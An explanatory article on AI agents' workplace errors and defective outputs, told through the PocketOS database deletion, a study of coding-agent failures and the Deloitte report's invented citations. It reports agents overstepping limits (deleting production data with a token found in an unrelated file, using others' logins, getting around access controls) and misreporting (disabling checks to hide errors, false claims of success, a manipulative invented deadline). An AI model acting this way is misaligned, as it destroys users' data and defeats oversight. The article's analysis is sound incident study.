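# AI agents at work: erroneous actions and defective outputs, and how they differ from manipulation

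## What AI agents do at work and the four ways their conduct can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop to take actions towards a goal, as well as producing text. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers' queries, search internal knowledge bases and write code. Agents sometimes delete the wrong records, misread instructions, give bad advice or hand in reports with wrong figures. These ordinary failures are called erroneous actions and defective outputs. In manipulation, by contrast, the agent steers a person's beliefs or choices through deception, pressure or other means that bypass their judgement. Employers have a practical reason to distinguish the two, since a check that catches a wrong figure may be useless against a message that persuades the checker to skip the check.

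### One payment, step by step

*Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, gives the example of a user who types "execute the bank transfer that I emailed Alice about". Suppose the user is a clerk in an accounts department and Alice is her manager. A chatbot without tools could only respond in text, perhaps by explaining how to make a transfer or drafting a note to the bank, and the clerk would still have to make the payment herself. An agent can make the payment for her. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a controller that turns what the user wants into procedures in real software.

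A control program receives the clerk's instruction and passes it to the model with a description of the available tools, such as a mailbox search and the company's online bank. The model produces a short plan to find the email, read the amount and account number, and make the transfer. It then issues a tool call, a command to other software, to search the clerk's sent mail for messages to Alice. The control program runs the search and adds the email it finds to the model's input. Next, the model issues another tool call containing an amount, an account number and a date, and the bank's software returns a reference number. The model can then issue a further call or treat the task as complete, in which case it reports to the clerk that the money has been sent.

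*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow by this cycle of planning, acting and observing. The cycle lets an agent recover from a failed step, for example by trying other words when a search finds nothing, but it can also carry an error into later steps. If the search finds two emails to Alice about different transfers and the model picks the older one, every later step will look correct, because the bank accepts the order, the reference number is genuine and the report reads well. A chatbot that made the same mistake would have shown the clerk the wrong amount without moving any money. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that small conceptual mistakes can grow into irreversible changes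 once a model has direct access to the tools that carry out its commands.

The same model that chose the actions also writes the closing report, and unless somebody builds in a check, nothing compares that report with the bank's own records. The material for such a comparison usually exists in what Reid and colleagues call the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and results. However, a clerk may see only the final message.

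### Scaffold, permissions and the place of the worker

The control program, the mailbox connection and any standing instructions belong to the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the program that runs the loop and reserve "scaffold" for the added tools and memory, whereas *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, treats the two words as equivalents. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) also applies "scaffold" to all the software around the model. This broad sense is more useful for tracing failures, because a payment can go wrong anywhere in this code. For example, a search tool that returns only the ten newest messages could hide the right email from a model that is working normally.

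Shapira and colleagues describe a working scaffold in some detail. They ran six agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. Plain text files held each agent's operating instructions, its persona and facts about its user, and OpenClaw inserted these files into the model's input at every turn. Further files served as long-term memory and as a daily log. The agents had email accounts, a chat channel and a command line, and they could rewrite any file in their workspace, their own instructions included. By default a timer started a new turn every thirty minutes, so that an agent could deal with a waiting email without a fresh request. (In practice the timers were buggy, and people often had to step in.)

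Permissions determine which systems an agent can reach and what it can do there. When installed on a personal computer, OpenClaw has access by default to all the files, credentials and services on the machine. Shapira and colleagues instead put their agents on isolated virtual machines, where an owner could grant access to one service at a time and could, for example, let the agent read a calendar but not change it. The clerk's employer can similarly choose what access to grant. Searching a mailbox requires only permission to read. Sending money requires more, and the company can cap the amount or require a person's approval. Such approval requirements govern the agent's autonomy, meaning how far it can decide and act without anyone stepping in.

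Written instructions limit an agent less reliably than software does. If the instruction file tells the agent never to pay a new supplier, the model has to interpret that instruction like any other text, and may misinterpret it. A bank connection that rejects unfamiliar account numbers blocks the payment regardless of what the model produces.

A company also chooses whether the agent supports the clerk or works without her. In augmentation, the worker does the task with the agent's help. The agent finds the email and fills in the transfer form, and the clerk checks the details and releases the money. In automation, the agent does the task alone, so invoices that arrive overnight are paid before anyone starts work. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) use these two terms to label every risk in their study, *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, but acknowledge that they simplify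 a continuum. A company that lets the agent settle small invoices alone and sends large ones to the clerk uses both. Even when the clerk checks a transfer, she may still miss the mix-up between the two emails. In its announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the country's digital ministry, MDDI, warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past.

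### The four categories and where they come from

La Malfa and colleagues sort the risks of workplace agents into 15 categories under four themes. Three themes cover consequences for workers, organisations and society, such as lost skills or financial losses. The remaining theme, "agent execution risks", covers the agent's own conduct and has four categories.

| Category | Definition | Example from an accounts office |
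|---|---|---|
| Erroneous action | The agent misreads data or a situation, advises wrongly, mishandles data or carries out a task wrongly. | The agent takes the older of two emails and pays last month's invoice again. |
| Defective output | A work product of the agent, such as a report, a figure or code, falls short of what the task required. | The agent's month-end summary leaves out every transfer from the last day of the month. |
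| Discriminatory outcome | A group of people gets unjustified worse treatment or worse results, whether or not anyone intended it. | The agent holds back expense claims from staff with foreign names more often than equally sound claims from others. |
| Manipulative behaviour | The agent steers a person's beliefs or choices by deception, pressure or another route that bypasses their judgement. | The agent invents a deadline so that the clerk will approve a transfer without checking it. |

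Erroneous actions here are mistakes in what an agent interprets, recommends or does, while defective outputs are flaws in what it produces and hands over. Bad advice therefore counts as an erroneous action, even though it is only text, and invented content counts as a defective output.

To build the taxonomy, La Malfa and colleagues took 2,078 computer-based tasks from 209 job roles in O\*NET, a United States government database of occupations. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write up to five risk scenarios for each task, prompting it to consider the agent's capabilities, its dealings with people and its wider effects. This produced 8,356 scenarios, each with a severity rating and a label for automation or augmentation. They then added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases of reported cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and the 11 failure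 cases that Shapira and colleagues had documented. Their starting scheme was the taxonomy in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the harms in 499 publicly reported incidents into 12 categories. GPT-4o-mini matched the generated scenarios to that scheme, and the researchers matched the real cases by hand. The researchers then looked for recurring themes among the unmatched scenarios and turned these into new categories or sub-categories.

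Real events make up 233 of the 8,589 cases, or less than 3%. A language model generated the rest as scenarios of what might happen. Erroneous actions are the largest category among the generated scenarios, but La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading that share as the rate at which agents err in real offices. The choice of tasks, the wording of the prompt and the model that wrote the scenarios may all have shaped the proportions. Forty-five workers rated a sample of 450 scenarios from their own occupations and gave them an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. That is decent evidence that the scenarios describe recognisable situations, but it doesn't show how often they occur, because a worker can find a mishap plausible without ever having seen one. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for naming the ways agents can go wrong than for measuring how often they do.

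### Questions that separate the categories

La Malfa and colleagues also tested whether their categories were distinct by comparing the written descriptions. The descriptions shared almost no vocabulary, with an average similarity of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and had limited overlap in meaning, at 0.24. But the test covered only definitions. When an agent makes a wrong payment or sends a misleading message, someone still has to decide which category the failure belongs to, and they can largely do this by asking four questions.

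*Did the act or product miss the task's standard?* The standard comes from the instruction, read with the context a competent worker would bring to it. The clerk wanted one transfer and the agent made another, so comparing the trace with the email is enough to establish the error, without any theory of the agent's aims. The failure is an erroneous action if it lies in something the agent did or advised, and a defective output if it lies in work the agent handed over. Not everyone separates the two. Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm summarising Singapore's framework for agents, lists flawed code under erroneous actions, next to an appointment on the wrong date. The label matters little in such cases, provided the investigator knows whether to examine a step or a document.

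*Did the agent aim at the bad effect?* Words like "aim" need care when applied to software. Reid and colleagues use "plans" for output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and they say the word does not imply human-like understanding or intent. Shapira and colleagues likewise use mental terms only to describe observable behaviour. On that basis, an agent has functional intent when it does something because of the effect it will have, and would act differently without that effect. Li and colleagues ask a simpler version of the question about each of their incidents, namely whether the harm was intentional and whether its nearest source was human or technical.

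For the invented deadline in the table, suppose the agent tells the clerk that the bank stops taking transfers in ten minutes, when it actually takes them until six o'clock. If the agent got the wrong time from an outdated web page, it should make the same claim whether or not an approval is pending. If it makes the claim only when it needs the clerk's approval to finish a task, the claim's effect on her is the better explanation. A single log will seldom be enough to tell which explanation is right, but repeated runs with and without the approval step might be.

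Manipulation targets a person's judgement, but an agent can also do something forbidden without trying to influence anyone. When the bank refuses its credentials, it might find a colleague's login in a shared folder and use that to complete the transfer. This is an unauthorised action, a step that serves the agent's task but that its instructions or permissions ruled out. The agent may have made the payment exactly as the clerk wished, and it did so without working through anyone's beliefs, so neither error nor manipulation describes it well. None of the four headings in the table covers this conduct, but the Singaporean framework has a separate heading for unauthorised actions. The false deadline is manipulation because it would work through what the clerk believes.

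Some harms show only when groups are compared. A week's delay on one expense claim looks ordinary, but a comparison of several hundred claims may show that similar ones wait longer for one group of staff than for another. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, gives as its example of a safety failure a system that serves some users worse than others without being explicitly told to. This is a failure whether or not anyone intended it. The trace of a single run may contain nothing odd, so an employer who reviews failures one at a time could miss the problem for years.

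The answer to more than one of these questions can be yes for the same event. For example, the agent might misread dates on expense claims whenever the day comes before the month, and reject those claims as late. Each rejection is an erroneous action, which the clerk could find by opening the file. If most of the staff who write dates that way are from the overseas offices, the same bug also produces a discriminatory outcome, which she could miss even after opening a dozen files.

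## Erroneous actions

An erroneous action is a failure in something the agent does or advises, such as the clerk's duplicate payment. Programmers have documented many of these failures because they tend to post detailed complaints when a coding tool goes wrong. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collects 547 safety failures of coding agents from public issue trackers, where users report software problems. The collection includes real examples of most kinds of erroneous action.

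An agent can misread data, context or intent. It misreads data when it takes a wrong value from the right source, for instance by reading 3 April as 4 March. It misreads context when it is wrong about the situation it is working in. One coding agent relied on a project file that was eight days out of date, concluded that a working login system was broken, and proposed deleting and rebuilding it. An agent usually misreads intent because an instruction is ambiguous. A clerk who asks an agent to "clear" the overdue invoices wants them settled, as any colleague would understand, but the agent might delete them from the ledger.

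Mishandling data means deleting, overwriting, corrupting or exposing records. In another reported case, an agent's file-writing tool stripped bytes from multi-byte characters, which corrupted the text. An agent can also carry out a task wrongly without mishandling data. For example, one agent crashed a live web service by adding a software library without checking that it could run there.

These kinds often occur together. A mistaken deletion often results from a misreading, so an investigator who writes "the agent deleted the file" has recorded the harm but still has to find the error.

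### Slips and mistakes

In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason separated failures of execution, such as slips, from failures of planning, or mistakes. A clerk who means to pay £4,180 but types £4,810 has made a slip. If she pays last month's invoice because she believes it is this month's, she has made a mistake, even if she makes the payment exactly as planned. Comparing the payment with her own note of what she meant to pay will expose the slip but not the mistake, because the mistaken payment matches the note.

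The distinction between mistakes and slips seems to suit agents, because an agent often writes its plan down. An investigator can compare the plan in the trace with the instruction, where a mismatch points to a mistake, and then compare the tool call with the plan, where a mismatch points to a slip.

However, the written plan may not be what produced the action. A person who slips did intend the action she failed to carry out, whereas a language model generates its plan and its tool call by the same process, one piece of text after another, and the plan does not necessarily determine the call. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that a model's explicit reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind its final outputs. In an apparent slip, the model could therefore be correctly carrying out something it never wrote down.

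The loop complicates this further because the model can revise its plan after every tool result. An agent might drop a limit that the user set an hour earlier, write a new plan without it, and execute that plan perfectly, so comparing its actions with the latest plan would reveal no error. Reason used a separate word, "lapse", for failures of memory, which describes this case better than "slip" or "mistake". The scaffold can also fail when the model doesn't. Where the file-writing tool damaged the text, the model may have supplied the right characters, in which case the agent as a whole slipped but the model made no error. Reason's terms still give an investigator two useful comparisons, provided nobody treats the results as findings about what happened inside the model.

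*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by where they appear in the trace, which avoids the question of intention. It divides ten kinds of failure into three groups called reasoning, control flow and action.

| Group | Kinds of failure | Example from an accounts office | Nearest of Reason's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The agent uses irrelevant or misleading information, lacks essential information, overlooks something in the history, or departs from its instructions. | The agent takes the amount from last month's email. | Mistake, or lapse if it overlooked something it had already read |
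| Control flow | The agent stops too early, continues after the task is complete, or repeats steps without reason. | The agent pays eight of ten invoices and stops. | No close match |
| Action | The agent's action contradicts its reasoning, it calls a tool incorrectly, or the tool fails while running. | The plan names the right supplier and the tool call contains another supplier's account number. | Slip, unless the tool itself failed |

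Control flow is the useful addition, because an agent that repeats the same search forty times may have a sensible plan and issue a correct command each time. Its error is failing to move on. The action group mixes agent errors with failures outside the agent's control. If the bank's server is down, the payment fails through no error by the agent, which can err only in how it responds. The heading for departures from instructions also mixes different cases, since it covers both instructions the agent misunderstood and instructions it overrode to get the task done. Overriding an instruction is an unauthorised action, but the position of the failure in the trace doesn't show which of the two happened.

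### How small errors accumulate

Agents often need many steps to finish a task, and a small chance of error at each step can become a large chance over the whole run. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, about 82% of 20-step runs contain no error. At 95%, only about 36% do, so an agent that is slightly less reliable on each step can be far less reliable over a whole task.

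Real steps are not independent, partly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has 99% reliability per step on easy tasks, which make up nine in ten, and 59% on hard ones. Its average reliability per step is still 95%, but about 74% of runs are free of error, double the share that the simple formula gives, because the errors cluster in the hard tasks. An employer who knows only the average cannot tell whether an agent's errors are clustered like this or spread evenly across tasks.

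Long runs can push the result the other way, because as a session grows, the model has more text to keep track of and more chances to lose an early instruction. An agent might be 99% reliable on each of the first ten steps and 95% reliable on each of the next ten. Someone who tested it only on ten-step tasks would predict an 82% chance of completing all twenty steps correctly, when the true figure would be about 54%.

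Errors also lead to further errors. One agent in the collection by Al Hasan and Biswas detected a process using the full capacity of four processor cores, then worsened the overload by starting more servers in the background. In an eight-hour session, another agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work, and its user reported damage to 23 days of development. Such further errors increase the damage, but they don't lower the chance of an error-free run, because the first error has already ruled that out.

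Checking and recovery can greatly increase the share of runs that succeed. If the agent with 95% reliability per step has a check that catches four errors in five and allows one retry with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time. About 79% of 20-step runs then end with every step right, up from 36%. This assumes that the check never rejects good work, that the failed attempt did no lasting harm, and that the check doesn't tend to miss the same errors the agent makes. If the same model rereads its own work with the same misunderstanding, it might catch only one error in five, and the share of successful runs would rise to just 44%.

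Capable agents sometimes correct themselves without an outside check, so Bi and colleagues note that an early failure may have nothing to do with how a run ended. They look for the "decisive" error, the one whose later effects best explain the bad result. This error is hard to find, and an investigator who starts from the last visible symptom can easily blame the wrong step. When Bi and colleagues asked language models to diagnose failed runs directly, the best, GPT-5.1, reached 18% accuracy. Their own tool, AgentScope, first turns the run into a structured map of steps and then tests each step against definitions of the ten failures. On runs in which human annotators had marked the faulty step, AgentScope found that step at best 78% of the time for automatically generated agent systems and 34% for hand-built ones.

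Recovery from an erroneous action depends on whether the action can be undone. A failed search wastes a few seconds, and the agent can run it again. A deletion may be permanent, so it can cause serious harm even if every other step in the run was harmless.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. The firms depended on this live database, which PocketOS kept with a cloud provider called Railway. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

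The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before anyone knew whether the data could be saved. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

The agent was working on what Crane calls a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It encountered a credential mismatch: its login details did not match what the system expected. To fix the mismatch, it decided to delete a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

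To do this, the agent needed access to Railway's API, the interface other software uses to send commands. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it also allowed its user to delete volumes.

The agent then sent a delete command for a volume that held production data. When Crane later asked why, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had neither checked where the volume was in use nor read Railway's documentation. This explanation is weak evidence because the model generated it after the event, but such a guess fits the agent's other steps, which were all meant to repair a staging problem.

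Railway's API accepted the token and carried out the command immediately, without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the whole deletion took nine seconds. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The command also deleted the volume's backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. By then, PocketOS was running on the old backup, which was missing three months of reservations.

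Reports of the case disagree about how much data was lost, mainly because they date from different days. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss", which matches Crane's first post. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a message of 27 April in which Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab states that the customer has all of it back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database*, a news report of 30 April, cites both Crane and Railway as saying the data is back. The lasting loss was therefore probably small, although the incident did cause disruption.

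Accounts of the task differ as well. The OECD summary attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task", but neither first-hand account describes a misunderstood instruction. Crane and Abdelwahab both write that the agent ran into an obstacle and chose a destructive way around it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* is closer to their accounts, since it says only that the agent was working on a staging task and used a broadly scoped token. The difference affects the remedy, because clearer instructions help an agent that misreads its task but would have done little for one that was wrong about which data a command would reach.

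The founder and the provider also disagree about Railway's design. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so each one worked as a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or one environment within it, and that this token had the broadest access available. He concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious. None of the token types he lists would limit its holder to managing domains, which partly supports Crane's complaint. On backups, Crane relied on a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies off site for disasters. He does not say which copy the company restored. PocketOS could not reach a recent backup when it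 needed one.

### In what sense the error was the agent's

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such an event into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They borrow from aviation and other fields where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of conditions and do not stop at the last person to touch the controls. System factors stay the same from one use to the next, and are the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to the job, and include how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could reach. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, makes decisions or carries out actions. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws visible in an agent's behaviour or outputs, without assuming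 a human-like mind.

The PocketOS deletion has causes in all three parts.

| What happened | Type of factor | What could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent assumed that the volume belonged only to staging. | Cognitive error (understanding) | Looking up where the volume was in use |
| It chose deletion as a fix and did not ask anyone. | Cognitive error (decision-making) | A question to the developer, or a fix that the agent could reverse |
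| Written rules against destructive commands did not stop it. | System factor (system prompt and scaffold) | Software that blocks such commands |
| A token created for web domains could delete volumes. | Contextual factor (tools) | A token with less authority |
| The API deleted the volume at once. | Contextual factor (tools) | A delay, such as the 48 hours on Railway's website |

The table has no row for the lost backups because their loss did not cause the deletion, although it made the damage worse. The framework covers why an agent went wrong, and an investigator has to ask separately why the damage was so large.

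No row covers an error of execution either. The command was well formed and had its normal effect. In Reason's terms the deletion was a mistake, though the label depends a little on how one describes the plan. The agent carried out the plan perfectly if the plan was to delete this volume, but not if it was to delete some staging data. Even in the second case, the failure came from a false belief about the volume rather than a botched command, so "mistake" is still the better word.

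The written rules, as the agent quoted them, prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user had asked for them. The deletion was a command to a cloud provider, not a git command, so a literal reader could conclude that the rule did not apply, although Crane treats the deletion as a plain violation. Ezell and colleagues list an underspecified system prompt among their system factors, and this seems to be an example. The gap in the wording explains part of the failure, but it does not excuse the agent's choice, because any experienced developer would have understood what the rule was for.

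Crane presented the event as a failure by Cursor, by Railway and of backup design, and left the model's part in it for a later article. Abdelwahab puts more weight on the agent, which in his view worked from a loose interpretation of its task and had no real sense of how far the damage could spread. Both men had an interest in how the event was explained, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells the service that carried out the deletion.

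A competent engineer with the same token and documents might also have been surprised that a token for web domains could delete a database, or that the backups would be deleted with it. Those were failures of the environment. But she would hardly have tried to fix a login problem by deleting a volume she had not identified. No instruction called for that step and nobody else involved chose it, so to that extent the error was the agent's own. This does not mean that the agent caused the whole loss or that the company running it is free of blame. Ezell and colleagues place cognitive errors closest to the incident but trace them back to system and contextual factors. In this case, a narrower token or a delay on deletions would probably have limited the same error to minor harm.

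"The agent" also covers both a model and the software around it, and the first-hand accounts do not separate what each contributed. Separating them would require the records that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have, above all a complete log of the model's inputs and outputs. Crane later showed the session log, the token and the project rules to an interviewer for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, which is more documentation than most incidents get.

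### The 547 failures of coding agents

Al Hasan and Biswas studied what goes wrong when coding agents do ordinary work for well-meaning users, as opposed to what attackers can make them do. They collected 16,586 issues from the public trackers of 13 systems, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used votes from three language models to narrow these to 789 possible safety failures. The lead researcher and two trained annotators then read the candidates, removed set-up problems, feature requests and bugs without real consequences, and confirmed 547 as safety failures. The annotators agreed closely with the lead researcher on two test batches, which suggests that other readers could apply the labels similarly.

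Each incident could carry several labels. The annotators found 134 destructive operations, meaning irreversible deletions of data, code or system files, and 89 cases in which the agent lost track of the state of the work or of limits set earlier in the session. They also found 24 incidents of damage to the computer's set-up or the deployment process, and ten of corrupted data. These labels come closest to erroneous actions as defined here. The most common label was violating an explicit constraint, which applied to 221 incidents, while 100 incidents involved agents getting around access controls. Many reports also mentioned false claims of success.

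Al Hasan and Biswas define a destructive operation as a deletion without authorisation, which only partly matches the category of erroneous actions. Their 134 cases include agents that misjudged what they were deleting as well as agents that disregarded a prohibition. The count measures how often users complained about destructive operations, but not how often a misjudgement caused them.

The annotators also scored severity from 1 to 5. They rated 176 incidents high, meaning severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and 150 critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm. Together these are almost 60% of the 547 incidents. Users reported lost data in 170 incidents and financial losses in 48.

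In one of the financial cases, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte dataset, small enough to attach to a couple of emails. The agent did not check the size of the data or the prices, chose a database meant for large companies at $375 a month, and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for work that should have cost about $30. It was a mistake in Reason's sense, and because every command had succeeded, no error message revealed it.

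More than 65% of the incidents arose while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Al Hasan and Biswas infer that giving an agent the power to change things makes a serious failure more likely. This is plausible, but the counts alone can't establish it, because developers may use agents more for bug fixing than for writing documentation. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate the chance of failure for any kind of task. Comparing the severity of reported failures gives somewhat better support, because the comparison depends less on how often people use agents for each task. Of the reported failures, 65% of those in bug fixing and 68% of those in set-up and configuration were high or critical in severity, while more than half of those in documentation and in optimisation were medium or below.

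Al Hasan and Biswas also assigned contributing factors, again allowing several per incident. The most common, in 244 incidents, was that the agent failed to put the user's constraints ahead of the main task. In 141 incidents the agent treated sensitive files or credentials like any others, and in 136 it acted on a plausible but false picture of the system. In 134 it had configured tools or interfaces wrongly. In 122 it pursued a substitute for the real goal, such as removing an error message by disabling the check that produced it. In 105 it failed to retrieve the true state of the project, as with the agent that trusted the outdated file.

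These explanations are less certain than the descriptions of what happened. A user's complaint usually describes what the agent did, but seldom includes the full trace that Ezell and colleagues consider necessary for finding a cause. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute dropped constraints to the model's internal attention mechanism, which goes beyond what a bug report can show. They are more cautious about whether the model or its scaffold caused a failure. In a sample of only 15 incidents, they traced nine to the model and six to the scaffold, and they call the result preliminary.

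The collection also covers only coding tools, whose users can often see at once that a program has stopped working. An agent that misreads a contract or pays the wrong supplier may leave no such signal. Severe cases are probably overrepresented, because people rarely report minor errors they fixed themselves. Companies that deal with failures internally leave no public record. Many of the reports concern Claude Code, and Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to the tool's popularity and its busy issue tracker.

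Some of the findings may also become outdated quickly. Reports of lost context peaked at 22 in September 2025 and then fell every month, to five in January 2026. Newer models that can take in more text at once may explain the decline, but Al Hasan and Biswas could not confirm this because the reports do not consistently include the model version.

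## Defective outputs and wrong advice that people act on

A defective output, meaning flawed work that an agent hands over, can be harder to notice than an erroneous action. ("Defective" has a separate technical meaning in product liability law.) PocketOS's customers knew within a day that something had gone wrong, because their bookings were missing. But when a report cites an invented source, its footnotes can look in order, and the defect can go unnoticed until somebody tries to find the source.

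Most defects are of four kinds, and each needs a different check.

| Kind of defect | Example from an accounts office | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated content | A memo on late payments cites a court ruling that does not exist. | Looking up the ruling |
| Omission | A list of unpaid invoices leaves out one of the company's three offices. | Comparing its total with the ledger's |
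| Unfit for its purpose | A manager who wants to know whether she can afford a new hire gets an accurate table of last year's wages. | Asking the person who has to use it |
| Hidden flaw in code | A script that finds duplicate invoices also picks out the monthly rent. | Running it on a copy of the real ledger |

Fabrication comes easily to a language model because it generates text by choosing likely continuations. A court citation has a very regular form, with two parties, a volume, a page and a year, so a model can produce a convincing one whether or not the case exists. Unless the scaffold looks the citation up, nothing in the process separates a real case from one the model has pieced together. Connecting the model to a library of real documents helps, but the model still writes the sentence that describes the document. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article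 by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found invented or false content at rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools built this way. (An agent that forges a test result to pass off unfinished work also fabricates, but that raises the further question of deception.)

Omissions usually begin before the agent writes anything. A search returns only the first page of results, or a tool fails and returns nothing, and the agent summarises what it has. Every line of the summary may be accurate, so a clerk reading it would have to know what is missing to notice the gap. She asked for a summary because she didn't have time to read the whole record.

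Work that is accurate and complete can still be useless. This can happen when the instruction left out what the work was for, or when the agent settled for a version of the task it could finish.

Flaws in code also go unnoticed because a program can run without an error message and still give wrong results in situations nobody tried. Tests help less when the same agent writes both the code and the tests, since both can rely on the same false assumption.

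Polish makes these errors harder to spot. People often judge work they cannot check by how careful it looks. That used to be a fair guide, because someone who wrote a full footnote had usually seen the book. A model can just as easily write a full footnote for a book that does not exist.

### Faults that raise no alarm

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 faults in a personal assistant that runs on OpenClaw. The assistant had about 40 scheduled jobs and sent digests and insights to its user over WhatsApp and Discord. Wu built it with Anthropic's Claude as a co-developer, while other models powered the assistant. All 22 faults occurred between 9 April and 2 June 2026, and each persisted for between 13 hours and 60 days while the automatic checks kept passing.

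An AI assistant reported an encoding bug to its user as news. Every night, a job sent the user's roughly 290 notes to a language model in batches and asked for noteworthy signals. A malformed character cut one request short, and the server returned an error message. The program that logged such errors wrote them to the same channel as the results, so the error text was cached among the findings. A second model call, meant to find themes across the cache, produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models), which the assistant sent to the user as a routine digest. The most important repair was adding a single redirection operator to send diagnostic messages elsewhere.

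Wu calls this pattern "fail-plausible", meaning that the system converts an internal error into fluent but false content. Four of the 22 faults belong to this class. Wu attributes them to the system that fed the model polluted text, arguing that the model did what it was trained to do. Fixing that system is the easiest repair, but Wu slightly understates the model's share of the fault, since a careful human analyst who found error codes in her notes would have asked why they were there.

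The other faults involved less invention and often lasted longer. Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because the operating system denied access. It also blocked Wu's diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that were recorded as normal. A tool can return an empty result because there is nothing to find or because it was denied access, and a summary based on that result won't mention a problem in either case. In another case, 67 automatic checks ran an empty command and passed for months. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking the system and seeing that a new check did not react.

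People noticed roughly 70% of the faults from what the assistant sent or failed to send, such as a shallow digest or a missing message. The system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none. This is partly because the study collected silent faults, and a fault that a test caught at once would not have become silent. The 70% also covers only faults that somebody eventually found, so it doesn't measure what proportion of all errors a reader catches, and this reader owned the system and knew what a normal digest looked like. Wu and Claude classified the faults without independent annotators and studied only one installation. These limits make the study weak evidence of how common each kind of fault is, though it is still good evidence of how such faults arise.

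### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, an automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and the department's policy. Its 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that do not exist.

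Australia's Department of Finance released a letter in which Deloitte explained where these references came from. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse code. Just before delivery, the Deloitte team also used generative AI to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case and to complete the citations in line with a style guide. The team supplied the source list and draft citations for the second task. The tools used for these tasks were ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own platform, which runs OpenAI models.

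Neither task looks risky, and neither needed an agent, only a prompt and some pasted text. But a model asked to complete a citation may fill in whatever is missing, and it can invent a whole book as easily as a page number. The invented material probably got in this way, although Deloitte confirmed in its letter only that the tools produced the errors.

According to Storyboard18's *Deloitte's AI fiasco*, Chris Rudge, a specialist at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited non-existent papers and experts and attributed an invented quotation to a Federal Court judge. On 22 August 2025 the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four works, including two books on the rule of law that the report attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford. Emails that DEWR released show a second query five days later about the report's citations of court cases. Titles such as *The Rule of Law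 and Administrative Discretion* sound plausible, and a civil servant who did not know the field would have had little reason to doubt them.

Deloitte's staff had training in the limits of generative AI and in checking its output against source materials, and someone reviewed the text. The review "corrected some errors", Deloitte wrote, but did not find them all.

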